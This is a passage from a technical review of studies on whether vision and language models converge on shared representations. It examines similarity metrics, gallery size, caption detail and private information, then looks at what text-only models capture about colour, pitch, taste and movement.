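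When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow with the gallery, at $k = n/100$, agreement stayed fairly stable. At 15 million items, each neighbourhood contains 150,000. This stability is expected, because the nearest 1% of a large random sample covers about the same region of a model's space as the nearest 1% of a small one, so a bigger gallery only measures the same overlap more precisely. The result confirms that 1,024 items were enough to measure agreement over the nearest 1%, but it can't show whether models agree on finer distinctions. Herbst and colleagues also varied gallery size at a constant ratio of $k$ to $n$, but only up to 1,024 items.

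Koepke and colleagues add a second control that defines neighbours by a similarity threshold. In each model, the threshold for a query is its similarity to its tenth-nearest fellow query, and every gallery item at least that similar counts as a neighbour. The score is the number of items in both models' neighbourhoods divided by the number in either. They tested this on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes of object, and raised the gallery from 1 to 49 images per class. Only mutual kNN with a fixed $k$ fell, while the new score, RSA, CKA and mutual kNN at $k = n/100$ held steady.

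Koepke and colleagues describe their main result as "alignment degrades with scale", which is a little misleading because adding photographs to a gallery doesn't change either model. They conclude in their own appendix that the shared geometry appears unchanged. The better reading is that the models never agreed much on fine distinctions, and the gallery was too small to show it.

### Do two models of the same kind pass the test?

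To check whether the test was too hard for any pair of models, Koepke and colleagues also used it to compare two sizes of OpenLLaMA with each other, and did the same for two sizes of DINOv2. With $k = 1$ and galleries of up to a million items, agreement stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for the language pair and between 0.35 and 0.45 for the vision pair. Agreement between vision and language models, also at $k = 1$, started at 0.058 and fell close to zero.

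This is strong evidence that the measure itself doesn't cause the fall, but the comparison favors agreement because two sizes of model from the same family are about as alike as separately trained models get. The ImageNet results cover a wider range of vision models, and their overlap also stayed flat as the gallery grew from 1,000 to 49,000 images.

The ImageNet scores between vision models did rise when the gallery held other pictures of the same class. Going from one image per class to twenty raised the scores at $k = 10$ from 0.48–0.68 to 0.73–0.82, because every model then picks ten pictures of the right class. Much of that agreement doesn't require fine distinctions within the class, since two models that each chose ten pictures at random from the other nineteen in the class would share about half of them. High same-modality scores can therefore also reflect broad categories, which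 is a reason to rely more on the $k = 1$ results.

Koepke and colleagues reproduce the original experiment's famous trend with a gallery of 1,024 items, but it largely vanishes with a million items and a small fixed $k$, when every language model scores near zero. Scores that low leave little room for a trend, so this is weaker evidence against growing agreement than the results for newer language models. It does show that the better models in that set had not begun to agree with DINOv2 on close neighbours.

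### Sound and video

Koepke and colleagues repeated the scaling test with text and audio, and with text and video. They kept the same 1,000 queries while growing the gallery from 1,000 to 100,000 items, and agreement at a fixed small $k$ fell again. The fall is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of Wikipedia photographs or of DINOv2.

The finest comparison in these galleries covers the nearest 0.01% of items (ten neighbours among 100,000), which is coarser than the image test. The calibrated video result of Gröger and colleagues is coarser still, covering the nearest 1% of 1,024 clips.

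### Thousands of times chance

One objection is that 0.008 is still far above chance. With ten neighbours among 15 million items, the chance score $k/n$ is only about 0.00000067, so 0.008 is about 12,000 times chance. (Koepke and colleagues give a factor of 800, which fits a gallery of one million.) In the small gallery, the score was only about 14 times chance, so relative to chance, agreement got much stronger as the gallery grew.

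How much agreement does a large multiple of chance require? Suppose two models sort a gallery into the same $m$ equal groups and pick neighbours at random within each group. Each group has $n/m$ items, so the expected overlap is

$$\frac{k}{n/m} = m \cdot \frac{k}{n},$$

or $m$ times chance. A score of 12,000 times chance is therefore what two models would get by agreeing on 12,000 groups of 1,250 images and on nothing finer. The small-gallery score corresponds to about 14 groups.

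Agreement on categories alone is enough to produce an enormous multiple of chance, so the multiple is not evidence of agreement about individual neighbours. But "coarse" would be an odd word for a sorting into 12,000 groups, which is much finer than animals against vehicles, or even ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

But the score may not come from the models sorting items the same way. It rests on about 80 shared neighbours, and Koepke and colleagues report that most of the few matches they found in the largest galleries were near-duplicates that their filter had missed, such as a crop shifted by a few pixels. A few leftover copies could account for much of the multiple over chance. The researchers also answer that nobody disputes some shared structure, and that models trained on overlapping internet data should be expected to share broad categories. Chance is the wrong comparison for a claim about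 convergence. A better comparison is with two models of the same modality, which keep choosing the same nearest neighbour for a third to three-fifths of the items, while a vision model and a language model almost never do.

The same point changes how to read the "Aristotelian" result that agreement about local neighbourhoods survives null calibration. Calibration corrects for chance, but it doesn't help the test detect finer distinctions. The surviving agreement is about the nearest 1% of a gallery in which a lighthouse's ten nearest neighbours can include a brewpub.

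Calibration would probably not remove the 15-million score either. Shuffled captions would give about 0.007 shared neighbours in total on average, compared with the 80 or so observed. The agreement would be statistically significant but tiny. So Gröger and colleagues are right that the models share neighbours beyond chance, but the evidence is stronger for agreement about which items are roughly near each other than about which are nearest.

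### Three directions that dominate the score

The gallery experiment depends on one measure. Koepke and colleagues also compared measures on ImageNet, using photographs with long machine-written descriptions, which favour agreement. They used the agreement between vision models as a ceiling. Agreement between vision and language reaches 83% to 92% of that ceiling when measured by CKA, but only 51% to 58% when measured by RSA over all pairs of images.

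To find the source of this gap, they kept only the few directions along which each model's representations varied most, recomputed the distances and the RSA correlation, and then added the other directions back. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, on 5,000 images spread evenly over the classes, the correlation peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest.

The top three directions account for 27% and 31% of the variation in the two models but 80% of the weight in CKA. Disagreement in the remaining directions therefore barely affects CKA, which, on the same reduced representations, fell by only 0.01 from its peak. The smaller directions affect RSA more because they often determine which of two similar distances is larger.

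The pattern extends beyond OpenLLaMA. Koepke and colleagues repeated the analysis with twelve language models, once for individual images and once for class averages. The peak came at three directions in 23 of the 24 cases.

Koepke and colleagues argue that the remaining, smaller directions aren't just noise, and their comparison of models within the same modality is convincing evidence for this. Adding those directions lowered the correlation from its peak by only 0.02 between two vision models and by 0.003 between two language models. Noise in either model would have lowered it more, so the smaller directions must hold something that models of the same modality largely share. They also point out that a model's reduced distances resemble its full distances more closely as directions are added back, but this would happen even if those directions were noise, so it doesn't support their claim.

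But Koepke and colleagues go too far when they write that the other modality "never matches" this finer structure. Each model's distances in the three large directions correlate at about 0.7 with its own full distances. If the large and small directions contributed independently, the large ones would account for about half of the variation in distance (0.7 squared). With no correlation between the models in the smaller directions, the overall correlation would then be about $0.75 \times 0.49 \approx 0.37$. The observed value is 0.55, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.36 in the smaller directions. This estimate is rough because cosine distances don't add exactly this way, but it suggests that the models agree weakly on the finer structure.

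Herbst and colleagues found that preserving most of the agreement in mutual kNN takes about 100 dimensions, not three. The two results are compatible. A few large contrasts can put hundreds of thousands of mostly unrelated pairs in roughly the right order, but picking ten neighbours out of 1,024 takes more detail, some of which the models evidently share.

*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) supports the ImageNet analysis with a separate test. It groups items into clusters and finds substantially more agreement between the cluster centres than inside the clusters, across datasets and models. The first ten directions of variation captured most of the agreement. The pairs that contributed most had cosine similarities between 0 and 0.6, so they were not close neighbours.

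Some drop in agreement within clusters is expected between any two models, because items in a cluster differ less and small discrepancies can reverse their order. Two vision models, for example, would also agree less about fifty pictures of beagles than about a mix of beagles and lorries. A fair test must measure how far the cross-modal score falls below a same-modality score at the same level of detail.

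### Inside a category

Koepke and colleagues computed RSA separately within each ImageNet class and averaged the results. They also computed it between class averages, which removes the differences among individual pictures. The comparison fits poorly with their claim that the gap is largest at the finest grain.

| What RSA compares | Cross-modal agreement as a share of the same-modality ceiling |
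|---|---|
| Class averages | 84% (0.79 against 0.94) |
| Images within one class | 77–85% |
| All images, across classes | 51–58% |

Relative to the ceiling, vision and language models order the pictures within a class about as similarly as they order the classes. Agreement is lowest when all images are compared at once, whereas it would be lowest within classes if it simply faded from coarse to fine distinctions.

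The order of images within a class can't explain that low figure, because the global score depends almost entirely on individual images from different classes. In a set of 5,000 images with five per class, fewer than one pair in a thousand comes from the same class. Averaging over each class restores most of the agreement. The truncation results fit this, since adding the smaller directions lowered the correlation by 0.10 to 0.25 for individual images but by only 0.05 to 0.08 for class averages.

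One possible explanation is that the two models recognise similar differences but weigh them differently. Suppose the distance between two photographs is a weighted sum of how much their objects differ and how much their settings differ. We can then compare a photograph of a husky in snow with one of a beagle on a sofa and one of a snowmobile in snow, to see which is closer. Suppose the beagle photograph differs from the husky photograph by 0.2 in object and 1 in setting, and the snowmobile photograph differs from it by 1 in object and 0 in setting.

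A model that gives objects a weight of 1 and settings a weight of 0.2 puts the beagle at 0.4 and the snowmobile at 1.0. A model with the opposite weights puts the beagle at 1.04 and the snowmobile at 0.2. Within a class, where only settings vary, the two models would order images identically. Their orderings would also match for class averages, where the settings largely cancel out, but would differ for many pairs of individual images from different classes, which is the pattern in the table.

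The within-class result also has weaknesses. Koepke and colleagues chose the best pair of layers separately for this measure, using 30 images from each of 150 classes, so the layers that agree about order within a class may not be the ones that agree about the global order. The result is also a percentage of a ceiling, which can look high because the ceiling is low. The ceiling here is the agreement between vision models, which is probably lower within a class than across classes.

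An earlier version of the study, however, provides independent evidence of agreement within classes. Koepke and colleagues took one query image from each ImageNet class and had DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA each find its nearest neighbour. The captions averaged 981 words. With one image per class in the gallery, the models chose the same neighbour 23.1% of the time, although both found the correct class only 11.7% of the time. They often agreed on a reasonable wrong answer, such as a library for a bookstore.

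With 49 images per class, DINOv2's accuracy at finding the right class had risen to 46.1% and OpenLLaMA's to 58.0%, but the two models chose the same image only about 11% of the time. Koepke and colleagues take this as proof that the two models organise the inside of a class differently.

An 11% match rate is more than five times what we would expect if the models shared only the class. Two models that always landed in the same class and then picked at random among its 49 images would match about 2% of the time. Koepke and colleagues also tried captions consisting of the class name alone, which contain no information about individual pictures. Agreement then started higher, at 0.42 with one image per class, and fell to near zero as the gallery grew. Purely categorical agreement follows this pattern, but agreement with the detailed captions did not. Some of the matches may be near-duplicates,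 but the within-class RSA result makes it unlikely that they all are.

The two models therefore share more than broad categories, at least when the captions are detailed. A nearest-neighbour test is stricter than RSA within a class, because it depends only on the closest few pictures instead of weighting every pair equally. On that test, with ten neighbours on ImageNet, vision and language models agree far less than vision models agree with each other, at every caption length Koepke and colleagues tried.

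## What happens when one modality lacks information that the other has?

The caption "Lighthouse on Schiermonnikoog" doesn't include the colour of the tower, the weather or where the photographer stood, and the photograph doesn't include the name of the island. A vision model given the photograph and a language model given the caption therefore can't represent all the same information, however good they are.

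Koepke and colleagues distinguish two reasons why such models might differ. The first is an information ceiling, where the caption leaves out things that the image shows. The second is an organisational difference, where both models have the information but arrange it differently, for instance because one gives more weight to objects and the other to settings. They argue that vision and language models each have a different *Umwelt*, the biologist von Uexküll's term for the perceptual world an organism lives in.

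The two explanations predict different effects from richer captions. If missing information limits agreement, then agreement should keep rising as captions describe more, and should approach the level found between two models of the same modality. If the models organise information differently, agreement should level off below that point even when the captions contain everything relevant. Most of the uncertainty in the results below arises because it is hard to tell whether captions do contain everything relevant.

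### Cutting captions down and building them up

In a preliminary test, Huh and colleagues (2024) took images with very dense descriptions, had Llama 3 8B summarise each description to various lengths, and measured how closely the representations of vision and language models agreed at each length. Average agreement across the models rose with caption length. The researchers suggested that denser captions bring the pairing of images and text closer to one-to-one.

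Herbst and colleagues repeated this with newer models and the human-written DOCCI descriptions. They had Qwen3-8B shorten each description to roughly 75%, 50%, 25% and 10% of its length by dropping visual details, not just by using fewer words to express them. With the images unchanged, agreement fell as the descriptions got shorter, but the ranking of model pairs hardly changed. The amount of detail in the descriptions affects how high the scores are, but it doesn't explain why some pairs agree more than others.

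The rewriting was imprecise. In the example Herbst and colleagues print, the "10%" version of a 177-word description of a teddy bear has 35 words, about a fifth of the original. The 50% version says the bear's paws rest on the floor, which the original doesn't mention. Errors like these could lower agreement a little by themselves, but they are unlikely to account for the whole fall.

Both experiments remove detail from a full description, so neither tests what happens when detail is added to the original. Koepke and colleagues instead had Gemini 3 Flash write seven descriptions of each ImageNet photograph, ranging from one sentence of under 15 words to at least 1,000 words. They compared DINOv2 with 12 language models at each length. Agreement rose with length at first, then levelled off somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Measured by RSA over all images, the plateau was little more than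 half of the same-modality ceiling.

The same pattern appeared on the 1,024 Wikipedia images. As captions got longer, RSA rose from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82, with little further gain after about 250 words. Richer captions closed only about a third of the RSA gap between the lowest cross-modal score and the agreement among language models reading the same text.

All of these results show that short captions reduce agreement between modalities. Koepke and colleagues also conclude that the remaining gap comes from differences in how the models organise information. Part of their evidence is that models of the same modality agree closely at every caption length, but missing information would produce the same pattern. Two language models that read the same caption lack the same details, so they can agree almost perfectly whatever the caption leaves out. Their conclusion therefore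 depends on the plateau in agreement as captions get longer, and it assumes that a 1,000-word caption contains more relevant information than a 250-word one.

### Can machine-written captions settle the matter?

That assumption may be wrong for several reasons. The prompt required Gemini to keep adding detail about textures, materials and lighting until it reached 1,000 words. Some of the added text may be padding, or may describe things that do little to distinguish one photograph from another. Gemini can also describe only what its own image processing preserves. If it misses the exact angle of a dog's head, even the longest caption will lack that detail.

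Averaging over a caption's tokens could also produce a plateau. A longer caption can contain more information, but each detail makes up less of the average. A detail that takes up ten words of a 1,000-word caption contributes only about 1%. The language model would then have the information, and the plateau would result from the averaging rather than from an information ceiling or a difference in how the two models organise what they know.

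The vector also depends on what the caption emphasises. If a description has 50 words about a dog and 400 about the garden behind it, its vector will probably mostly reflect the garden. Part of what looks like a language model's way of organising images may therefore come from how Gemini describes them.

Some evidence that the two modalities' representations are organised differently doesn't depend on the plateau. With the same captions, agreement on the order of pictures within a class comes much closer to its same-modality ceiling than agreement on the order of all pictures does. The captions evidently contain enough detail to order similar pictures fairly well, so missing detail alone doesn't easily explain the lower overall figure. The shortfall also isn't limited to machine-written text, since agreement on the full human-written DOCCI descriptions stays well below agreement between two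 vision models.

Koepke and colleagues propose, as future work, the more direct test of trying to reconstruct an image from its caption. A simpler version would have a separate system use either the 250-word or the 1,000-word caption to pick the right photograph from a set of close lookalikes. If the system picked more accurately with the longer caption, that caption would contain more usable information, and a flat agreement curve would then be good evidence that the representations are organised differently. Without such a check, experiments with machine-written captions can show that an information ceiling exists, but not that longer captions have removed it.

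### Controlling what the two modalities share

Synthetic data avoid this problem because the experimenter knows what each modality contains. Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, built such data from three blocks of features: a shared block $x_r$ and two private blocks, $x_{u_1}$ and $x_{u_2}$. The two modalities are

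$$x_1 = [x_r,\, x_{u_1}], \qquad x_2 = \phi([x_r,\, x_{u_2}]).$$

The function $\phi$ is a small neural network that scrambles the second modality without losing information. Adding layers to $\phi$ makes the two modalities look more different. Each item has a label computed from a fixed number of features, and $U$ of those features come from the private blocks. At $U = 0$, both modalities contain everything relevant to the label.

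Tjandrasuwita and colleagues trained a separate network, called an encoder, on each modality and compared the two encoders using a version of CKA that corrects for small samples. The highest agreement between any pair of encoders fell consistently as $U$ rose, with a rank correlation between −0.83 and −1.00, depending on how many layers of scrambling they used.

They also tested whether deeper encoders increase agreement. The encoder for the scrambled modality had one to ten layers, and its spare depth is that number minus the number of scrambling layers. The table gives the rank correlation between spare depth and agreement.

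| Private features behind the label ($U$) | Correlation of spare depth with agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 0.49 |
| 8 | −0.05 |

Scrambling changes the form of the data but preserves its information. Deeper encoders largely compensated for scrambling when both modalities contained the relevant information, but extra depth stopped helping when much of that information was present in only one modality.

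The synthetic results give a reason to be careful with the organisational explanation, because more capacity reduced differences of form while differences of information remained. If vision and language models behaved the same way, a gap that persists in the largest models would suggest missing information, contrary to what Koepke and colleagues conclude. But both synthetic encoders learned to predict the same label. DINOv2 and a language model have different training objectives, which could keep their representations apart even with identical information.

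$U$ counts features that the label depends on, so varying it mainly changes what training rewards the encoders for keeping. Private information that is useless for the task may reduce agreement only slightly, because an encoder can discard it.

Tjandrasuwita and colleagues then tested real models. For each image in the Wikipedia set, they used GPT-4 to write ten captions, with the share of content absent from the image rising from 10% to 100% in steps of 10%. They used a separate text model to confirm that the captions moved steadily further from the original in meaning. The highest agreement between DINOv2 and the language models fell as the share of absent content rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95.

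The result is almost inevitable at the top of this range, because a caption that shares nothing with its image gives the two models no common content to represent. The captions also lose shared content as they gain private content, so the experiment can't show whether adding private information reduces convergence when the shared information stays intact.

### When agreement tracks performance

Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found that whether better models agree more also depends on how much useful information the modalities share. In the synthetic data, agreement and accuracy rose together when $U$ was 0. As $U$ grew, the median correlation between them moved towards zero, and beyond $U = 3$ it was negative in some runs. Deeper encoders still performed better at every level of $U$, so when $U$ was high they could improve without agreeing more.

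The language models showed a milder version of this. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues plotted each language model's agreement with DINOv2 against how well it predicts text. The slope was 0.112 when 10% of the caption content was private, 0.071 at 50% and 0.024 at 90%. At 50%, the rank correlation was still 0.90, so better language models generally agreed more with DINOv2, but the difference was smaller than at 10%.

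They also trained separate models for video, audio and text on several existing datasets. AVMNIST pairs pictures of digits with recordings of people saying them, so the picture and the recording both convey which digit it is. There, the correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.89 for the vision models and 0.72 for the audio models. On MOSEI, where the task is to recognise emotions in videos, all six correlations were negative, ranging from −0.09 to −0.64. Tone of voice and choice of words can each convey something about emotion that the other doesn't, so a model may do better by keeping information specific to its own modality.

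Private information doesn't always turn the correlation negative, though. On MUStARD, a set of television clips for detecting sarcasm, all six correlations were positive (at most 0.44), even though a sarcastic speaker's words and tone often conflict. These datasets also differ in more than the amount of shared information, and only the synthetic experiment isolates its effect.

The practical question is whether to force two models to agree. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues tested this by training CLIP to recognise film genres from posters and plot summaries, with only 1,024 labelled training examples. The quantity the model learned to minimise was

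$$L = L_{\text{sup}} + w\,L_{\text{CLIP}},$$

where $L_{\text{sup}}$ measures errors in genre, $L_{\text{CLIP}}$ penalises a poster and its plot summary for being far apart, and $w$ sets the strength of that penalty. Before this training, they had used separate vision and language models to estimate how steeply performance rose with agreement for each of ten genres.

Increasing $w$ generally improved performance for the four genres with the steepest slopes. For the other six, it either brought no benefit or made performance worse. The boundary between the two groups falls between slopes of 0.080 and 0.090, which is a small difference to base a rule on, and 13 more genres in the dataset weren't tested this way. The result supports the idea that forcing agreement helps on some tasks and harms others, but there is still little evidence that the slope can predict which.

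### Several captions for one image

Even when an image and its caption overlap in content, many other captions could describe the same image, and many other images could fit the same caption. Koepke and colleagues tested this with one dataset with 11 machine-written captions for each real photograph and another with 12 generated images for each text prompt. They started with one caption or image per item and added the others to the gallery one at a time.

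| Measure | Adding images, up to 12 per prompt | Adding captions, up to 11 per image |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual kNN, $k = 10$ | fell from 0.119 to 0.012 | fell from 0.110 to 0.008 |
| RSA | stayed between 0.56 and 0.59 | stayed between 0.37 and 0.40 |
| CKA | stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 | stayed between 0.47 and 0.50 |

Most of the fall in mutual kNN comes from how the metric counts neighbours. Suppose the 12 images made from the prompt "a red bicycle against a wall" all look alike. For each image, the other 11 are enough to fill all ten neighbour places. All 12 share one caption, which the procedure removes from the text neighbours because it is the query itself. The text neighbours are therefore captions of other scenes, and the two lists have almost nothing in common, even though the models' representations of any given image or caption haven't changed.

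Koepke and colleagues found that the scores still fell when they counted any neighbour from the right source as a match, not just the exact image or caption. The scores also fell on real Wikipedia data, where 7.1% of captions belong to more than one image and 24.6% of images have more than one caption, so the decline isn't specific to generated images.

Their abstract counts the finding that agreement "decreases with non-bijective data" as evidence against convergence. Their analysis supports only the narrower conclusion that mutual kNN gives misleadingly low scores when one side has more items per source than the other. RSA and CKA, computed on the same vectors, barely changed. The result is a good reason not to use plain mutual kNN on such data, but it is weak evidence about whether the models converge.

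He, Trott and Khosla (2025) reached what looks like the opposite result in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, where they pooled captions instead of listing them separately. For each of 1,000 COCO photographs, they averaged the language model's vectors for five human captions. They measured agreement by fitting a linear map from one model's vectors to the other's, then correlating the map's predictions with the real vectors for items not used in the fitting.

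Agreement rose with each caption that He and colleagues added. They used paraphrases written by Gemini to average up to 15 captions per image, and the gains levelled off at around ten. Averaging the vision model's vectors for several generated images of the same caption also helped, up to about seven images. When they shuffled the pairing of images and captions, agreement stayed near zero however many they averaged. The results were similar overall when measured with CKA, but averaging images helped less.

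Koepke and colleagues keep every caption as a separate item, so differences among captions of the same photograph affect which items count as neighbours. By contrast, He and colleagues average each image's caption vectors into one before comparing anything, which removes those differences and restores the one-to-one pairing.

A small calculation shows how averaging can raise agreement without any change in the models. Suppose a caption's vector has a part that reflects the scene and an independent part that reflects the wording, with equal variance. If a vision model predicts the scene part perfectly and the wording part not at all, its prediction correlates with the average of $m$ captions at

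$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 1/m}}.$$

That is 0.71 for one caption, 0.91 for five and 0.95 for ten, and further captions add little. This resembles the curve that He and colleagues found. It also fits their observation that averaging captions helped when predicting language from vision, and averaging images helped when predicting vision from language, since averaging makes the target less noisy.

He and colleagues interpret the higher agreement after pooling captions as evidence of a shared core of meaning that doesn't depend on modality. That is a reasonable conclusion about the core, but the gain comes from discarding what varies between captions. Some of that variation is only wording, particularly in the paraphrases, but some may be real information, since one person mentions the bicycle's basket and another the colour of the wall. The gain therefore shows that the models share the stable part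 of the description, but not how they handle the rest.

### Private information behind a high score

Missing information doesn't always lead to a low score. Suppose that in each of two models, a share $a$ of the variance comes from common features and the remaining $1-a$ from private ones. Suppose also that the common and private features are independent and have the same number of dimensions, and that the variance within each group is equal in every direction.

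CKA can be computed from covariances between neurons, as in the discussion of width. Only the common features vary together across the two models, so the numerator is proportional to $a^2$. Each model's own covariance includes both blocks, so the denominator is proportional to $a^2 + (1-a)^2$. This gives

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{a^2}{a^2 + (1-a)^2}.$$

CKA is 0.5 at $a = 0.5$ and 0.94 at $a = 0.8$, although in the second case a fifth of each model's variance has no counterpart in the other model. Squaring gives the larger block disproportionate weight, so the score approaches 1 much faster than the shared portion does.

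The effect is stronger when the private information is spread thinly. If the common features occupy $p$ dimensions and the private ones $q$, the formula becomes

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{a^2/p}{a^2/p + (1-a)^2/q}.$$

When $p = 3$, $q = 300$ and $a = 0.3$, CKA is 0.95, even though 70% of each model's variance is private. This value of $a$ is close to the share of variance that the three largest directions had in DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA. CKA stays high because the private variance is spread over so many directions that no single one changes the score much. A linear map from one model to the other would reveal the difference, because it could recover only 30% of the variance.

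## What do models trained only on text miss about how things look, sound and feel?

A single caption leaves out most of what its photograph shows, but a language model is trained on billions of sentences, including descriptions of the colour of lemons, the sound of oboes and the feel of wet sand. Together, those sentences might contain a lot of information about how a thing looks, even if no single one does.

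Claims about what such a model knows often run together three abilities:

- **Stating a perceptual fact**, such as that lemons are yellow.
- **Ordering items by a perceptual quality**, such as placing orange between red and yellow.
- **Representing a particular scene in detail**, such as the exact shade of one lemon, where the light falls on it and what is behind it.

A model trained only on text can find a lemon's colour stated outright in many places. It has to piece together the order of colours from many texts, and it can learn the details of a particular scene only if somebody wrote them down.

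### Colour names

Colour is the best case for recovering perceptual order from text. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) used 330 colour samples, each named by 51 people. Each sample has coordinates in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance corresponds to how different two colours look. For each of the 18 most common names, the researchers averaged the coordinates of the samples given that name. They then compared the distances between these averages with the similarities between the names' vectors in the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA.

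The score was Kendall's tau, a rank correlation equal to the share of comparisons in which two orderings agree about which of two distances is larger, minus the share in which they disagree. The best layers of BERT and ELECTRA scored between 0.13 and 0.26, and RoBERTa reached 0.33 in one setting. Shuffling the colours removed the correlation. A tau of 0.25 is a real but loose match, with agreement on about 62% of comparisons, compared with 50% for unrelated orderings.

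In a second test, which gave much stronger results, Abdou and colleagues fitted a linear map from the language models' vectors to CIELAB coordinates. It explained about 75 percentage points more of the variation than a map fitted to shuffled colours. But they represented each colour sample by averaging the vectors of the names people had given it, weighted by how many people chose each name. A sample that 30 people called blue and 21 called green was therefore a 30:21 mixture of the two names' vectors, and those proportions alone reveal a lot about its colour. A linear map should be able to recover them even if the 18 names had random vectors.

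The results are another reason to treat the tau scores as the better evidence. When BERT processed colour names without a surrounding sentence, its average tau across layers was 0.01, yet the linear map still scored 0.73.

### How word counts can carry an order

A model doesn't need to see anything to put colours in order, because people use similar colours to describe similar things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small collection of texts mentions three colours near four other words this often:

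| | brick | flame | yolk | lemon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| orange | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| yellow | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With each row as a vector, the cosine similarity is 0.65 between red and orange, 0.53 between orange and yellow, and only 0.15 between red and yellow. This places orange between the other two, although no text contains a statement that it looks like a mixture of them.

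Raw counts favour common words, so researchers usually convert them to pointwise mutual information,

$$\text{PMI}(w,c) = \log \frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)},$$

which measures how much more often a word $w$ and a context word $c$ appear together than they would by chance. Abdou and colleagues tried vectors made from nothing but these values and got a tau of 0.11 to 0.17. FastText, an older method that learns one fixed vector per word, reached 0.23, about as high as BERT.

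The same reasoning can produce a whole colour wheel. Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, point to an argument by Karkada and colleagues that such shapes come from a symmetry in word statistics. In a simplified version, take $n$ hues around a ring and suppose that the association between two of them depends only on how many steps apart they are:

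$$M_{ij} = g(i-j).$$

The main directions of variation in any such table are waves around the ring. If $g$ falls off smoothly with distance, the slowest wave accounts for the most variation, apart from a constant that all hues share. Hue $j$ then gets the coordinates

$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi j}{n},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi j}{n}\right),$$

and the hues lie on a circle in the right order. The months of the year also form a ring in language models, and nobody sees months. A ring therefore shows that a model has learned which items are neighbours, and nothing more specific about what they look like.

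Huh and colleagues derived a similar colour layout from how often colours occur near each other in photographs, as their hypothesis would predict.

But a match on 18 colour names can't show how finely a model represents colour. Abdou and colleagues report that the agreement came from broad clusters, such as violet being near purple and far from olive, and apparently not from the order of colours within a cluster. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) finds a related weakness in newer models. Descriptions containing a basic colour term, such as "bright red", matched CIELAB three to four times as well at their peak as descriptions without one, such as "dull teal". The models seem to organise colours around a few common categories and place the shades between them much less reliably.

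Even for models that process images, no single test shows how well they represent colour. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) distinguishes between matching distances in a colour space, matching people's similarity judgements and matching the fuzzy boundaries of their colour categories. It also cites a comparison of sixteen networks in which the caption-trained CLIP came closest to the fine detail of human similarity judgements.

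### Pitch, taste and timbre

Singh and Chopra looked for similar layouts in four open language models. Colours formed a ring and musical pitches an arc, most clearly in the middle layers and less so towards the output. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* reports the same rise and fall across layers for colour. One explanation in that paper is that perceptual similarity helps with intermediate processing, but the model only has to output word predictions.

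These results are less surprising given the inputs. Singh and Chopra gave colours as hex codes, which specify a mix of red, green and blue light, and pitches as frequencies in hertz. When prompted with the code #9B081A, the models produced descriptions that included "60% red, 3% green, 10% blue", which is the code converted to percentages. A model can use such numbers to put colours or notes in order without having learned anything about perception from descriptions. The model in Abdou and colleagues' experiment had only the names, so it could not use this method.

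For taste, Singh and Chopra gave the models only the names of the tastes. The models arranged basic tastes and mixtures roughly as people do, but agreement on individual distances was lower and noisier than for the other domains.

Asking models directly to judge similarity gives a comparable ranking. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), GPT-4's judgements correlated with people's at 0.92 for pitch and 0.57 for consonants. The correlations were 0.54 for taste, from GPT-3.5, and 0.42 for timbre, the quality that makes a violin sound different from a trumpet playing the same note.

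Siedenburg and Saitis (2023), in *The language of sounds unheard*, had ChatGPT rate instrument sounds on a set of descriptive scales. Its ratings only partly matched people's, but they agreed well on bright versus dark and deep versus high. Models seem to learn a sensory quality from text best when ordinary language has a scale for it, as it does for pitch, which people describe with numbers, note names and the words "high" and "low". Ordinary language has no such vocabulary for much of what distinguishes an oboe from a clarinet.

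### What people say they experience

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of models with people in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,442 words on 18 dimensions for which human ratings already existed. Seven dimensions were non-sensory, such as how pleasant or concrete a word is. Six measured how much people experience the concept through a particular sense, and five measured how much they experience it by moving a particular part of the body.

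The published article shows many of the correlations only in a chart. An earlier version, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), includes more of the numbers for the two OpenAI models. The figures for valence (how good or bad a thing seems) come from the published article.

| Dimension | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Imageability (how easy it is to picture) | 0.26 | 0.91 |
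| Vision | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Foot and leg movement | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Median, non-sensory dimensions | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Median, sensory and motor dimensions | 0.35 | 0.57 |

People also disagree with one another, so Xu and colleagues tested whether a model matched an individual rater less well than another person did. They found no evidence that the model did worse in 16 of 28 comparisons on non-sensory dimensions, 4 of 24 on sensory dimensions and 2 of 20 on motor dimensions. GPT-4 was the model in all six of those sensory and motor comparisons.

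The gap is clearer for movement than for the senses. Xu and colleagues also used RSA to test whether each model related words to one another as people did. For OpenAI's models, agreement with people was 0.13 standard deviations lower on the sensory ratings than on the non-sensory ones, but 1.87 lower on the motor ratings. For Google's models, both gaps were above two standard deviations. Xu and colleagues suggest that people write about bodily movement less often than about sensation, or that understanding movement depends more on having a body.

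### Did learning from images close the gap?

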